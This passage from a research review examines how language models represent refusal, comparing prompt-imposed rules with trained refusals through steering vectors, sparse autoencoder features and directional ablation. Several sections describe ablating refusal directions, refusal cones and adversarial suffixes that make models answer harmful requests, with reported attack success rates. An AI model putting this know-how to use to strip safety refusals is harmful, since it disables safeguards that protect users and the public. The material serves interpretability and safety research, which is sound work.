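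The models used mostly different attention heads for examples and instructions, though the overlap was larger than chance would predict. The two lists of 20 important heads had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists would share fewer than one on average. If a model can reach the same answer through largely different components depending on how the context sets the task, it might also refuse through different components depending on whether a prompt rule or its training calls for the refusal.

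Other studies add detail about where this happens. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) reports a clear onset layer in Llama models, beyond which swapping the activations of an instruction's keyword rarely changes the answer, presumably because the model has already passed the information on. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to be effective only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. In *MulDimIF* (2025), training improved instruction-following mainly by changing the attention modules, which carry information about a rule to the closing tokens.

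None of these mechanisms requires a representation of harm. But trained refusals also rely on attention to bring information about the request to the same closing tokens, so the use of attention can't distinguish the two pathways. Davidson and colleagues did not compare the attention heads they found with those involved in refusal.

### Different vectors for the same behaviour

A more direct test would compare the vector for an instructed behaviour with the vector for the same behaviour without an instruction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for 36 behaviours, such as willingness to accept changes to one's goals. They used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

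For each behaviour, they used difference in means to build seven steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat, each from a different kind of prompt. One kind contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, another contained five example answers, and a third had the answer already filled in. The rest combined these. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others.

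The lowest cosines exaggerate the difference because they compare activations from different positions. Braun and colleagues recorded activations at the answer itself when the prompt had one filled in, and one step earlier, when the model still had to choose, for the other prompts. Among those other prompts, cosines ranged from 0.32 to 0.44. That is far above chance for vectors with this many dimensions, but the instruction and example vectors are still more than 60 degrees apart. The "equally good" steering was also unreliable, since the vectors pushed the model away from the intended answer on roughly a third of the test questions.

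This finding supports the separate-pathway view less than it first seems to. It shows that instructions change activations in a distinct way, but also that vectors can point in very different directions and still have much the same effect, as Joad and colleagues showed for refusal. If a safety prompt's shift had a cosine of 0.35 with the refusal direction, the two might differ only because they were estimated from different prompts.

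### Prohibitions that work without a refusal

A model can obey a prohibition without refusing anything. For example, if the prompt forbids price comparisons and a customer asks what a kettle does and how its price compares, the assistant can describe the kettle and leave out the comparison. The closest experiments to this case are on forbidden words.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, estimated vectors for individual instructions in four open models. Each vector was the difference in mean activations at the last input token between the same requests with and without the instruction. For format instructions, such as answering in lowercase, adding the vector to the model's activations on requests without the instruction raised the share of answers in the right format from about 10% to about 30%.

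When the instruction prohibited a certain word, adding the instruction's vector made the word more likely to appear in the answer. Stolfo and colleagues instead estimated a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which made the word rarer.

So the vector for a ban mostly carried the banned content, not a general reluctance to answer. The refusal direction, by contrast, works for requests about both bombs and phishing. By analogy, the shop's rule might leave a trace of competitors' prices in the activations, which the model could use to recognise what to avoid. But the vector can't be the whole mechanism, because it pushed the model toward the banned content. A model that obeys the written ban must also be doing something that an average at one token and one layer failed to capture.

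*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looks at that missing part, using questions like "What is the capital of France?" with a ban on the word "Paris". The question makes the word likely, and the ban creates a competing signal that suppresses it. The ban clearly lowered the word's probability when models obeyed, but lowered it much less or not at all when they failed. Because the ban covers only one word, the model can obey it and still answer the question, for example by writing "the French city on the Seine". Nothing in that answer resembles a refusal, so there is little reason to expect the refusal direction to control it.

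However, banning one word is much simpler than banning a subject. The shop's rule covers any number of phrasings, and the natural way to follow it is often to decline the request.

### A push that varies from token to token

Steering vectors usually add the same amount at every token. To measure what a prompt adds at each token, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write an answer under a prompt that called for a trait, such as sycophancy. They then ran the finished answer through the model with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The answer is the same both times, so the difference at each token shows the prompt's effect there.

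In sycophantic answers from Llama-3.2-3B, the prompt barely changed the activations at many tokens but changed them strongly at others, especially at sentence markers and at "branching points", where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. Measuring a safety prompt's effect only at the last input token, as Zheng and colleagues did, therefore captures only part of it.

Heyman and Vandeputte then tried to reproduce the effect with a formula that keeps one direction but lets its strength vary:

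x′ = x + λ(x)z

λ(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

The vector z is the direction for the trait, and λ(x) is the strength of the push at a token with activation x. Training determines z, w and b. Suppose b is −3. If w·x is 2 at an ordinary word, λ is 0 and the word gets no push. If w·x is 5 at the start of a sentence, λ is 2 and the activation moves by 2z.

This worked very well for personality traits. With a separate push at every layer, the imitation produced the traits slightly more strongly than prompting did in two Llama models and clearly more strongly in a Qwen model, at equal coherence. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onward, the imitation matched the original prompt's activations more closely than a reworded prompt for the same trait did.

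It worked less well for format instructions. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained it to match the prompt's activations, four models followed these instructions 49% to 71% of the time, compared with 62% to 86% when given the written instruction. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the activations any closer. They concluded that one direction per layer is not enough to represent what the prompt does in those cases. Part of the shortfall arises because some instructions contain a detail that changes from case to case, such as the number of sections to write, which a fixed direction cannot represent.

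The two results have opposite implications for safety prompts. The uneven strength doesn't support a separate pathway, since directional ablation removes a direction at every token, however strongly the prompt acts there. If a safety prompt works like a request for sycophancy, it could act mainly along one direction, which could be the refusal direction. The shop's rule looks more like the format instructions, because the model has to retain a detail, "competitors' prices", and compare it with each request. A general instruction to be safe could fall into either group, and Heyman and Vandeputte did not test refusal.

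### Policy refusals that survived ablation

A small informal experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat comes closer to the question because it involved refusals and ablation. The experimenters compared two kinds of request that the model refuses: safety requests, such as those for instructions for making explosives, and policy requests, which asked the model to disclose secret refusal keywords or internal debug commands. They contrasted 100 safety requests with 80 harmless ones, and the policy requests with another 100 harmless ones.

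They estimated a safety direction and a policy direction by difference in means, following Arditi and colleagues' procedure. The best safety direction came from layer 12 and the best policy direction from layer 13, and the cosine between them was about 0.35 (roughly 70 degrees). When they ablated the safety direction, the model accepted the harmful requests but still rejected the policy ones. They had no explanation for this.

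The separate-pathway view predicts this pattern if refusing a policy request is like obeying a prompt rule, but the two are probably different. No operator had supplied a rule against revealing debug commands, so these look like trained refusals too. The requests are also impossible to fulfil, since a language model has no list of secret keywords to disclose. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of requests beyond a model's abilities partly survive ablation of the safety direction, which could explain the result without a separate pathway for rules.

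The cosine is also hard to interpret. In another test, with 20 harmful requests per subject, the same experimenters found a cosine of 0.35 between the directions for weapons and fraud, and 0.79 between those for fraud and self-harm. The directions for safety and policy requests were therefore no further apart than those for two kinds of harm, weapons and fraud. All of these results come from one quantised 7-billion-parameter model, which stores its weights at reduced precision, and from requests the experimenters wrote by hand.

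In their follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *refusal is complicated as hell an update*, they move to models of about 9 billion parameters and report two nearly perpendicular directions that control refusal for two categories of harm. They say they can't yet prove that directions with different geometry have different causes. If trained refusals alone can involve such different directions, finding another direction for prompt rules would not show that the rules work separately from trained refusals as a group.

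### Where the pathways could still meet

The evidence for separate processing is strongest for the early stage, when the model reads a rule and works out whether it applies. The model then has to turn "this question is covered" into a reply, and it could do so through the same late stage that turns "this request is harmful" into a refusal. In that case, ablating the refusal direction would disable the shop's rule even though the model had read it and correctly judged that it applied.

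Some of the studies that found differences also found signs of such a meeting point. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the heads shared by instructions and examples tended to be in later layers, and the activity of these heads became more similar with depth. Joad and colleagues built one direction from a mixture of all 11 of their refusal categories. Ablating it suppressed refusals broadly, including the kinds that removing the safety direction had only partly suppressed.

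*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to danger with refusals due to missing knowledge. Adding the direction for either kind of refusal generally made models refuse more, though the size of the effect varied greatly between model families. In a matched pair of requests, the part specific to each direction shifted the model's stated reason toward either safety or lack of knowledge. The kettle refusal could likewise share a final step with trained refusals and differ from them mainly in its explanation.

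If prompt rules and trained refusals shared a final step, it would matter only when the model obeys a rule by declining to answer. With the refusal direction ablated, the assistant might stop saying that it can't discuss other shops and simply describe its own shop's kettle, without quoting a competitor's price. A researcher who counted refusals instead of forbidden prices would wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

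## The case for separate inputs and a shared final stage

A chat model may decline to write a phishing email because the email would do harm, and decline to say what it had for breakfast because it doesn't eat. It has to recognize something different in each request, but both replies can open with the same apology. On an intermediate view of refusal, the model represents its reasons for declining separately, and they feed a decision to refuse that is at least partly shared. A prompt rule would be one more reason. Once the shop's assistant had worked out that its rule covers the kettle question, that result would feed the same decision as recognizing that a phishing email is harmful.

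This view is inferred from studies that mostly compare different kinds of trained refusal, and it is not an established account of safety prompts. If it is right, removing the refusal direction could weaken the effect of prompt rules without eliminating it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compare the broadest range of reasons for refusing, using 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that a model can't properly answer, because they treat it as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. The last uses XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

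For each category, the team took 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, and used the difference in their mean activations near the end of the prompt as the category's refusal direction. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B but reported cosines only for Gemma. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for general safety refusals and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain the gaps, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

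The distance between safety refusals and other refusals depends on the test set, even within one model. The direction for requests beyond the model's abilities had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the safety direction from one collection of prompts and 0.69 with the safety direction from another.

Joad and colleagues tested each direction by adding it while the models answered 200 prompts, half of them harmful. They chose the prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. We can learn little from this result alone, because the directions' effects can hardly differ once the model refuses almost everything.

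Moderate strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to reach 100% and 66%. Its effect was weaker at a given strength, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was nearly the same. Not every direction worked in every model. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%.

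The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma responded to a question about stealing from an old lady by saying it isn't a person and can't act in the physical world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it couldn't understand the question. This fits the intermediate view, in which a direction carries both a reason and a general push to refuse. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the first direction most often produced safety explanations.

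### What survived ablation

Ablating the safety direction in Gemma ended its refusals of requests for hate speech and for help with crimes. But 45% of refusals remained for requests that treat the model as a person, exceed its abilities or have no determinate answer, and 34% remained for incomplete requests.

Those figures also mean that more than half of the refusals in each of these categories disappeared, even though the direction came from safety prompts. This is what we would expect from partial sharing. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues selected the test prompts by whether Gemma had refused them, so we don't know how many Llama and Qwen would have refused without ablation.

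The team reports that ablating its mixed-source direction turned 70% to 87% of refusals into other answers, depending on the model. In the appendix, however, the figure for Qwen matches a direction built from 32 curated safety prompts rather than a mixture, and the figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five samples of short questions that the models had clearly refused. Plain mixtures, with three prompts from each category, removed an average of only 35% to 46% of refusals. The best direction for Gemma removed 97% of the safety and policy refusals but only 41% of the others. There is good evidence that many refusals share a component, but less evidence that removing any one component stops them all.

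Directions from single categories removed even less, at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. These directions mostly failed on their own kind of refusal too, so we can't conclude that each category has its own mechanism. Gemma's general safety direction removed only 2.5% of safety and policy refusals, although adding it had made the model refuse nearly everything. Since a vector that causes refusals when added can still be poor at removing them, a refusal that survives ablation may only mean that the researchers chose a poor vector.

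None of the 11 categories covers rules imposed by a prompt. The kettle question is harmless, complete and within the model's abilities, so it doesn't closely resemble any of them.

### Shared features inside different directions

Two directions can differ a good deal and still be combinations of the same components. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, then 0.97u + 0.26v and 0.26u + 0.97v have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

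Joad and colleagues looked for such parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

Most of the weights z are zero for any activation. Each direction d, together with its weight, is called a feature, and researchers try to interpret it from the texts that activate it. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer.

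The team ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. The team averaged the ten highest-ranked features for each category and added the result to the activations. In Gemma, this raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, much as the original directions had. Random features had much weaker effects.

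The overlap probably overstates how much the categories share. A list of 1,000 features is long when few are active at once, and ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts for comparison, which makes their lists more similar. The features are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 labeled one of them as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the data, but as requests for unsupported media when given only prompts about the model's limits.

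All of these activations come from the token just before the reply, when the refusal may already be determined. A shared core there is evidence for a common final stage, but the separate reasons for refusing may be easier to find earlier in the prompt.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the entire prompt, which comes after the formatting that closes the user's turn. The model has read the whole instruction at both positions. In a forum post of the same title, the researchers explain that they chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens were left out, which suggested that refusal takes shape at those tokens.

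To separate harm from refusal, the team used requests that the models had handled wrongly. Harmful requests that a model accepted tended to lie closer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to accepted requests by the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that a model refused likewise moved from the harmless group to the refused group. The team therefore took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. *HARC* (2026), which later proposed coupling the two in safety training, estimates both directions from the same 600 prompts and changes only the token position.

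Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone. They added a question after each instruction, asking whether following the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Models normally answered "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

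The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence from this test, because a general push to refuse should not produce an affirmative answer. The unchanged "No" is ambiguous because it is itself a word of refusal, so the refusal direction may favour it however the model interprets the instruction. Replying to a reader's related comment on the post, the researchers said the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

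Estimating the harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token causes another problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimated a harm direction at the same position, and in 71 of 75 runs the identity of that token explained the projections. Of the harmful instructions used to estimate the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction may reflect how instructions end. If Zhao and colleagues' prompts had a similar imbalance, it could explain some of their grouping, but it could less easily explain the change from "No" to "Certainly".

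Two of their other findings support separate inputs and a shared final stage. Harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. And when they retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness stayed largely the same, so the decision to refuse could change without much change in the recognition of harm that normally leads to it.

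A safety prompt about dangerous content could act on either representation, but the shop's rule would have to affect the decision without acting on the harm representation.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models can refuse because a request is harmful, but also because they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these two reasons under closer control than Joad and colleagues had. The researchers wrote sets of four nearly identical questions. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress or the building's management office. The model should decline the first request because the number doesn't exist and the second because it is private, and it should answer the other two. The researchers kept the 213 sets on which all six models behaved as intended.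 Three of the models were ordinary chat models, and the other three were versions that the team had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

The team subtracted the activation for each answerable question from the activation for its refused counterpart and averaged the differences. The resulting knowledge and safety directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. These values are higher than most of Joad and colleagues' figures, partly because the matched questions remove differences in subject and wording, and partly because they come from the layer with the greatest similarity.

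They also report that each direction extends 0.92 to 0.95 of its length along a shared direction halfway between the two. This follows from the cosine, so it adds no evidence. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, each extends √((1 + c)/2) along the line halfway between them, which is 0.94 when c is 0.75. The part at right angles to that line, which is specific to each vector, has length √((1 − c)/2), or 0.35, so a shared part of 0.94 still leaves quite a large specific part.

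Classifiers also transferred better in one direction than the other. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable counterparts was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge questions. One trained on the knowledge questions was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety questions, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. If prompt rules resemble knowledge refusals, a direction estimated from safety refusals might capture much of what prompt rules depend on, but a direction estimated from prompt rules might capture little of what safety refusals depend on.

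The component specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most layers and became strong only in the last few. The team concludes that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why, which is nearly the reverse of separate reasons feeding a common decision. But a model can't commit to refusing a request before it has detected something wrong with it, and transfer between classifiers was already uneven in early layers. The measurements all come from the last token of the prompt, so they could miss a reason already present at the request's own tokens, as Zhao and colleagues found for harm. The last layers could then be choosing words to explain a decision already made. Nobody has yet traced that whole sequence in one model.

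### Political and false refusals

Political refusals come closer to the shop's rule, because they depend on the subject of a question rather than harm. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied how open models, most of them Chinese, handle subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. He estimated a political direction from 24 sensitive questions and 24 comparable ones about other countries or events, and a safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi models, the cosine between the two directions was close to zero in nearly every layer. In a GLM model, the cosine reached 0.93 in the early layers but fell to 0.16 when he used a broader set of political questions.

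Cosines near zero are weak evidence against a shared stage, because most of these models seldom refused political questions. Yi never refused one in English, and Phi and DeepSeek refused about 6% and 4% of the prompts in Frank's control tests. The political direction in such models mostly separates political subjects from others, and there is little reason for it to contain a decision to refuse. Yi also supports the other half of the view, that detecting a subject and acting on it are separate steps, since its activations distinguished sensitive subjects but it still answered.

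Qwen3-8B refused more often. When Frank suppressed the safety direction, 35% of 48 answers were still political refusals and another 23% were evasive. When he suppressed the political direction instead, none of 96 answers were refusals, but many were nonsense. For example, the model replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

The surviving refusals are what we would expect if political subjects trigger refusal through a separate input. They resemble the policy refusals that survived ablation in the informal Llama-2 experiment. However, the safety direction in Frank's test apparently came from only eight pairs of prompts, and he later found that estimates from so few pairs can be badly wrong. For Yi, a safety direction estimated from eight pairs had a cosine of 0.83 with the political direction, compared with 0.06 for one estimated from 120 pairs. His intervention also subtracted between 2 and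 20 times the projection, which reverses it, whereas directional ablation sets it to zero.

False refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, provide a different test of the shared stage because they separate the decision to refuse from actual harm. Joad and colleagues derived a direction by comparing refused and answered benign prompts. Its average cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction, which comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones, was only about 0.10. If both kinds of refusal ended in the same decision, the two directions should have been more similar.

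That result is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests group with other refused requests at the end of the prompt. The teams used different models and measures. The false-refusal direction was also less stable than the others, and one check relied on just 23 false refusals. The conflict matters for prompt rules because a model that declines the kettle question is also refusing a harmless request, although the operator wants that refusal.

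### A cone of refusal directions

The final stage need not be a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. The regions have the shape of a cone, which consists of every mixture of a few basic directions that uses no negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

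If the basic directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), which uses a negative amount of the second direction. Negative amounts are excluded because they could turn a push toward refusal into a push away from it.

The team found these directions by adjusting random vectors rather than by computing them from average activations. They adjusted the vectors until adding one made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without much changing its answers to harmless ones. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

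Removing one of the cone's directions was often enough to make the model answer instead of refusing. If the directions were independent safeguards, each able to cause a refusal without the others, the refusals would have remained. Several refusal directions therefore don't give an operator several layers of protection.

There is some evidence for distinct parts, however. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers removed several of their representationally independent directions together. The attack success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and with four it exceeded the rate from removing the usual difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. The researchers also built adversarial suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions, and with these the model answered 36% of harmful requests.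 Text in the context can therefore affect refusal directions other than the usual one, so a safety prompt might do so too.

These directions may still be less distinct than they seem. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them toward the same target answers, produced by adding or ablating the usual refusal direction. They note that this may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

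### What this predicts for prompt rules

The three-number activations from earlier illustrate why a prompt rule might partly survive. Suppose the first number measures harm, the second measures whether a prompt rule applies, and the third represents the decision to decline. The refusal direction r = (3, 0, 4) then combines harm with the decision to decline, because harmful and harmless requests differ in both.

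Suppose a harmful request has the activation (3, 0, 4) and the kettle question, under the shop's rule, has (0, 5, 4). The third number is the strength of the decision to decline, which is the same for both. Ablating r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) turns the harmful request into (0, 0, 0). The kettle question has a projection of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 onto r̂, so ablation leaves it at (−1.92, 5, 1.44). It keeps 36% of its decision signal and all of the signal that the rule applies. The assistant still declines if a decision signal of 1 is enough for a refusal, but answers if refusal takes 2. Removing only the third number would erase the decision signal for both requests.

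The three views therefore make different predictions for prompt rules that a model follows by declining:

| View | After removing the safety direction | After removing the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| One pathway | Rules fail | Rules fail |
| Separate pathways | Rules hold | Rules hold |
| Separate inputs, shared final stage | Rules partly hold | Rules mostly fail |

Partial survival after ablation would not be enough to confirm the intermediate view, because a poorly estimated direction would also produce it. The experiment would first have to show that the ablation stops nearly all trained refusals in the same model. The last column is harder to test because nobody has isolated a core that works for every kind of refusal. Ablating the best direction for Gemma left 59% of refusals outside safety and policy in place, and refusals caused by prompt rules might survive in the same way.

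## Whether a safety prompt pushes along the direction that ablation removes

Ablating r̂ would disable a safety prompt most directly if the prompt worked by pushing activations along r̂. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts push requests along a "refusal direction", but that direction may not be r̂, which Arditi and colleagues estimated differently. No published study appears to have compared the two directions.

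### Two measurements under one name

Zheng and colleagues asked which way activations move as refusals become more frequent. Their arrow, w, has only four numbers, one for each principal component on their map, so comparing it with r̂ means converting it back to the full activation space with V, the matrix of those components:

u = Vw

The third and fourth numbers in w were usually close to zero, so u lies almost entirely in the plane of the first two components, the directions in which the activations varied most across questions and prompts. If refusal also depended on a direction with little variation, the map would have left it out.

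Arditi and colleagues compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They calculated the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer, for every formatting token after the request. They then tested these candidate vectors on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one whose ablation reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating it had to leave next-word probabilities on harmless requests nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) below 0.1. The vector also could not come from the top fifth of the layers.

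The third condition excludes the layer Zheng and colleagues used. Near the top of the model, a direction may represent only the first word of a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot", and Arditi and colleagues did not want to stop refusals by blocking words. Their chosen vectors came from layers about a quarter to three quarters of the way up. The only model both teams studied is the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, where Arditi and colleagues' vector comes from layer 14 of 32.

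| | Zheng and colleagues | Arditi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Paired "how to" questions, with and without safety prompts | Harmful instructions and unrelated everyday ones |
| Layer | Top | The best performer below the top fifth |
| Token | Last input token | The best performer among the tokens after the request |
| Calculation | Logistic regression on refusal rates, on a map of four components | Difference in means, in the full activation space |

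In Zheng and colleagues' paper, the arrow across the line between harmful and harmless questions on the same map is a closer counterpart to Arditi and colleagues' vector. Arditi and colleagues briefly discuss the paper in their survey of related research, and interpret it as separating harmfulness from refusal on the grounds that safety prompts shift activations in a distinct direction.

If that reading is right, the earlier paper gives the one-pathway argument less support than the shared name suggests. Safety prompts may well push along r if it mainly represents refusal, but not if it mainly represents harm, because Zheng and colleagues found that the prompts push in a different direction from harm. Arditi and colleagues' results slightly favour refusal, because an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed r, whereas an earlier study by other researchers had found that such suffixes barely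 changed the representation of harmfulness. But Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix, in one small Qwen model.

### Splitting the push in two

A direct comparison would be easy to make. Researchers could run a model on the same requests with and without a safety prompt, record the activation at one layer and token each time, and average the differences. The result, s, is the shift that the prompt causes. They would estimate r̂ at the same layer and token from requests without the prompt, and then split the shift:

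s = (r̂ᵀs)r̂ + s⊥

The first part lies along r̂, and the second, s⊥, is perpendicular to it. For example, if r̂ = (1, 0, 0) and s = (2, 3, 0), the first part is (2, 0, 0) and s⊥ is (0, 3, 0). The shift s has length √(2² + 3²) = 3.61, so its cosine with r̂ is 2/3.61, or 0.55. The square of the cosine, 4/13 or about 31%, is the share of the squared length that lies along r̂. The cosine would have to reach 0.71 for that share to be half.

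In activations with thousands of numbers, even 1% would be far above chance. But chance is a weak baseline, because adding any text changes the activations. A neutral system prompt of the same length would show how much of the shift comes from having a system prompt. A second control could describe a website as an archive of crime reports but forbid nothing. If that prompt moved activations along r̂ as far as a safety prompt did, the alignment would come from the topic of crime rather than the prohibition.

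### The closest measurements

Goel and colleagues measured how far their clinician-written protocol shifted activations along the direction, in standard deviations of the projections without the protocol. They first masked the five coordinates with the largest average size at each layer, because a few very large values can dominate a projection. They did not calculate what share of the protocol's whole shift lay along the direction. No study appears to have measured even the shift along the direction for a safety prompt that forbids something.

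*Self-Guard* (2026) calculates s by averaging a reasoning model's activations on harmful requests with and without safety prompts, then taking the difference between the two averages at every layer. It adds this difference to the prompted model's activations to strengthen the prompt's effect. Estimating r̂ in the same model and taking its dot product with s at each layer would be enough to show how much of the shift lies along r̂.

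In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied instructions and a refusal direction in the same vision-language models. They asked questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image. Telling the models to refuse when evidence was missing, or when a request "should not be answered", raised refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points. A safety instruction, which did not fit these harmless questions, changed refusals by −2 to +13 points. The effect therefore depended on the instruction's meaning, which would be hard to explain if every mention of refusal pushed the models equally toward refusing.

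The team also derived a direction from questions that the models refused or answered without any instruction. Adding this direction changed refusals under the various instructions too, but less than the instructions did. This result shows the effect of adding the direction, but not whether the instructions push along it. Suresh and colleagues caution that their intervention does not show that an unmodified model relies on this direction alone.

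### Why alignment does not prove mediation

Even an exact value for the aligned share would not show how later layers use the shift. Suppose r̂ points along the first coordinate, and a safety prompt changes a request's activation from (4, 0, 0) to (6, 3, 0). The shift has a cosine of 0.55 with r̂, and the aligned part makes up 31% of its squared length. If the model refuses whenever the first number is above 5, the aligned part causes the refusal, and ablating r̂ makes the model comply. If the model instead refuses whenever the second number is above 2, the remainder causes the refusal, and ablating r̂ does not prevent it.

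Comparing the aligned part with the distance between the harmful and harmless averages along r̂ may be more informative. If the averages are 4 apart, a push of 2 moves an average harmless request halfway to the harmful average. A push of that size could be enough to make the model refuse a borderline request, even if the prompt causes larger changes in other directions.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives evidence that small pushes along the refusal direction affect how often a model refuses. The researchers pushed a 1-billion-parameter model's activations along this direction while it answered jailbreak prompts, measuring each push in standard deviations of the model's projections. The model failed to refuse 74% of the time after a push of two standard deviations away from refusal, 48% with no push and 21% after a push of two toward refusal. The rate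 differed by 14 points between pushes of half a standard deviation in each direction. The automatic judge missed many refusals, so the true rates are probably lower, but the steady change in the measured rate suggests that this model has no single sharp threshold.

The same study shows that a cosine can be a poor guide to the effect of ablation. The researchers took refusal directions from models with a different pretraining run and rotated them to fit the coordinates of the model under test. In three models, ablating rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to the closest of the model's own candidate directions raised compliance 90% to 120% as much as ablating the model's own direction. In three others, ablating rotated directions with cosines above 0.9 raised compliance only 59% to 79% as much. A ceiling may partly explain the first result, since ablating the models' own directions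 had already removed most refusals, but it can't explain the second.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares training with context, although it does not study refusal. The researchers measured how fine-tuning changed activations in Llama-3.1-8B and how eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the prompt changed them in the base model. The two shifts were similar, with cosines of 0.64 and 0.72. But the fine-tuning shift measured on generic prompts was about as close to the one measured on multiple-choice prompts, with cosines of 0.70 and 0.68, and adding the generic-prompt shift had little effect on the behaviour studied, giving in to a cue in the prompt. A similarly high cosine between the effects of safety training and a safety prompt would therefore not show that both cause refusal in the same way.

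Goel and colleagues' result for Llama-3.1-8B, where reversing the protocol's drop in projection restored no refusals, is an example from refusal itself.

A low cosine can also be misleading, as Braun and colleagues' steering vectors showed. Heyman and Vandeputte found another case using evaluation data for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. When they used different methods to learn vectors that imitate a prompt at all layers together, the methods' vectors at any one layer had low cosines with one another, even where the resulting activations closely matched the prompted ones. They recommend studying one layer at a time while the prompt still acts on the others. For a safety prompt, that would mean leaving the prompt in place, removing the part of its shift along the refusal direction at one layer, and checking whether the model still refuses.

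### How the examples shape the direction

The result of any such test also depends on r̂, which researchers estimate from examples. The estimate can be very stable when the examples are all of one kind. *RAS* (2026) builds refusal directions for a Llama model from five different sets of safe and unsafe prompts, and the directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.94. Changing what the examples contrast can affect the estimate much more than switching between sets like these.

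Most studies compare harmful requests with everyday ones on unrelated subjects. The difference between a hacking question and a cooking question therefore includes the change of subject as well as any signal to refuse. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) tested whether comparing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, such as network security, would cancel the subject and give a purer refusal direction. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, it gave a less pure one.

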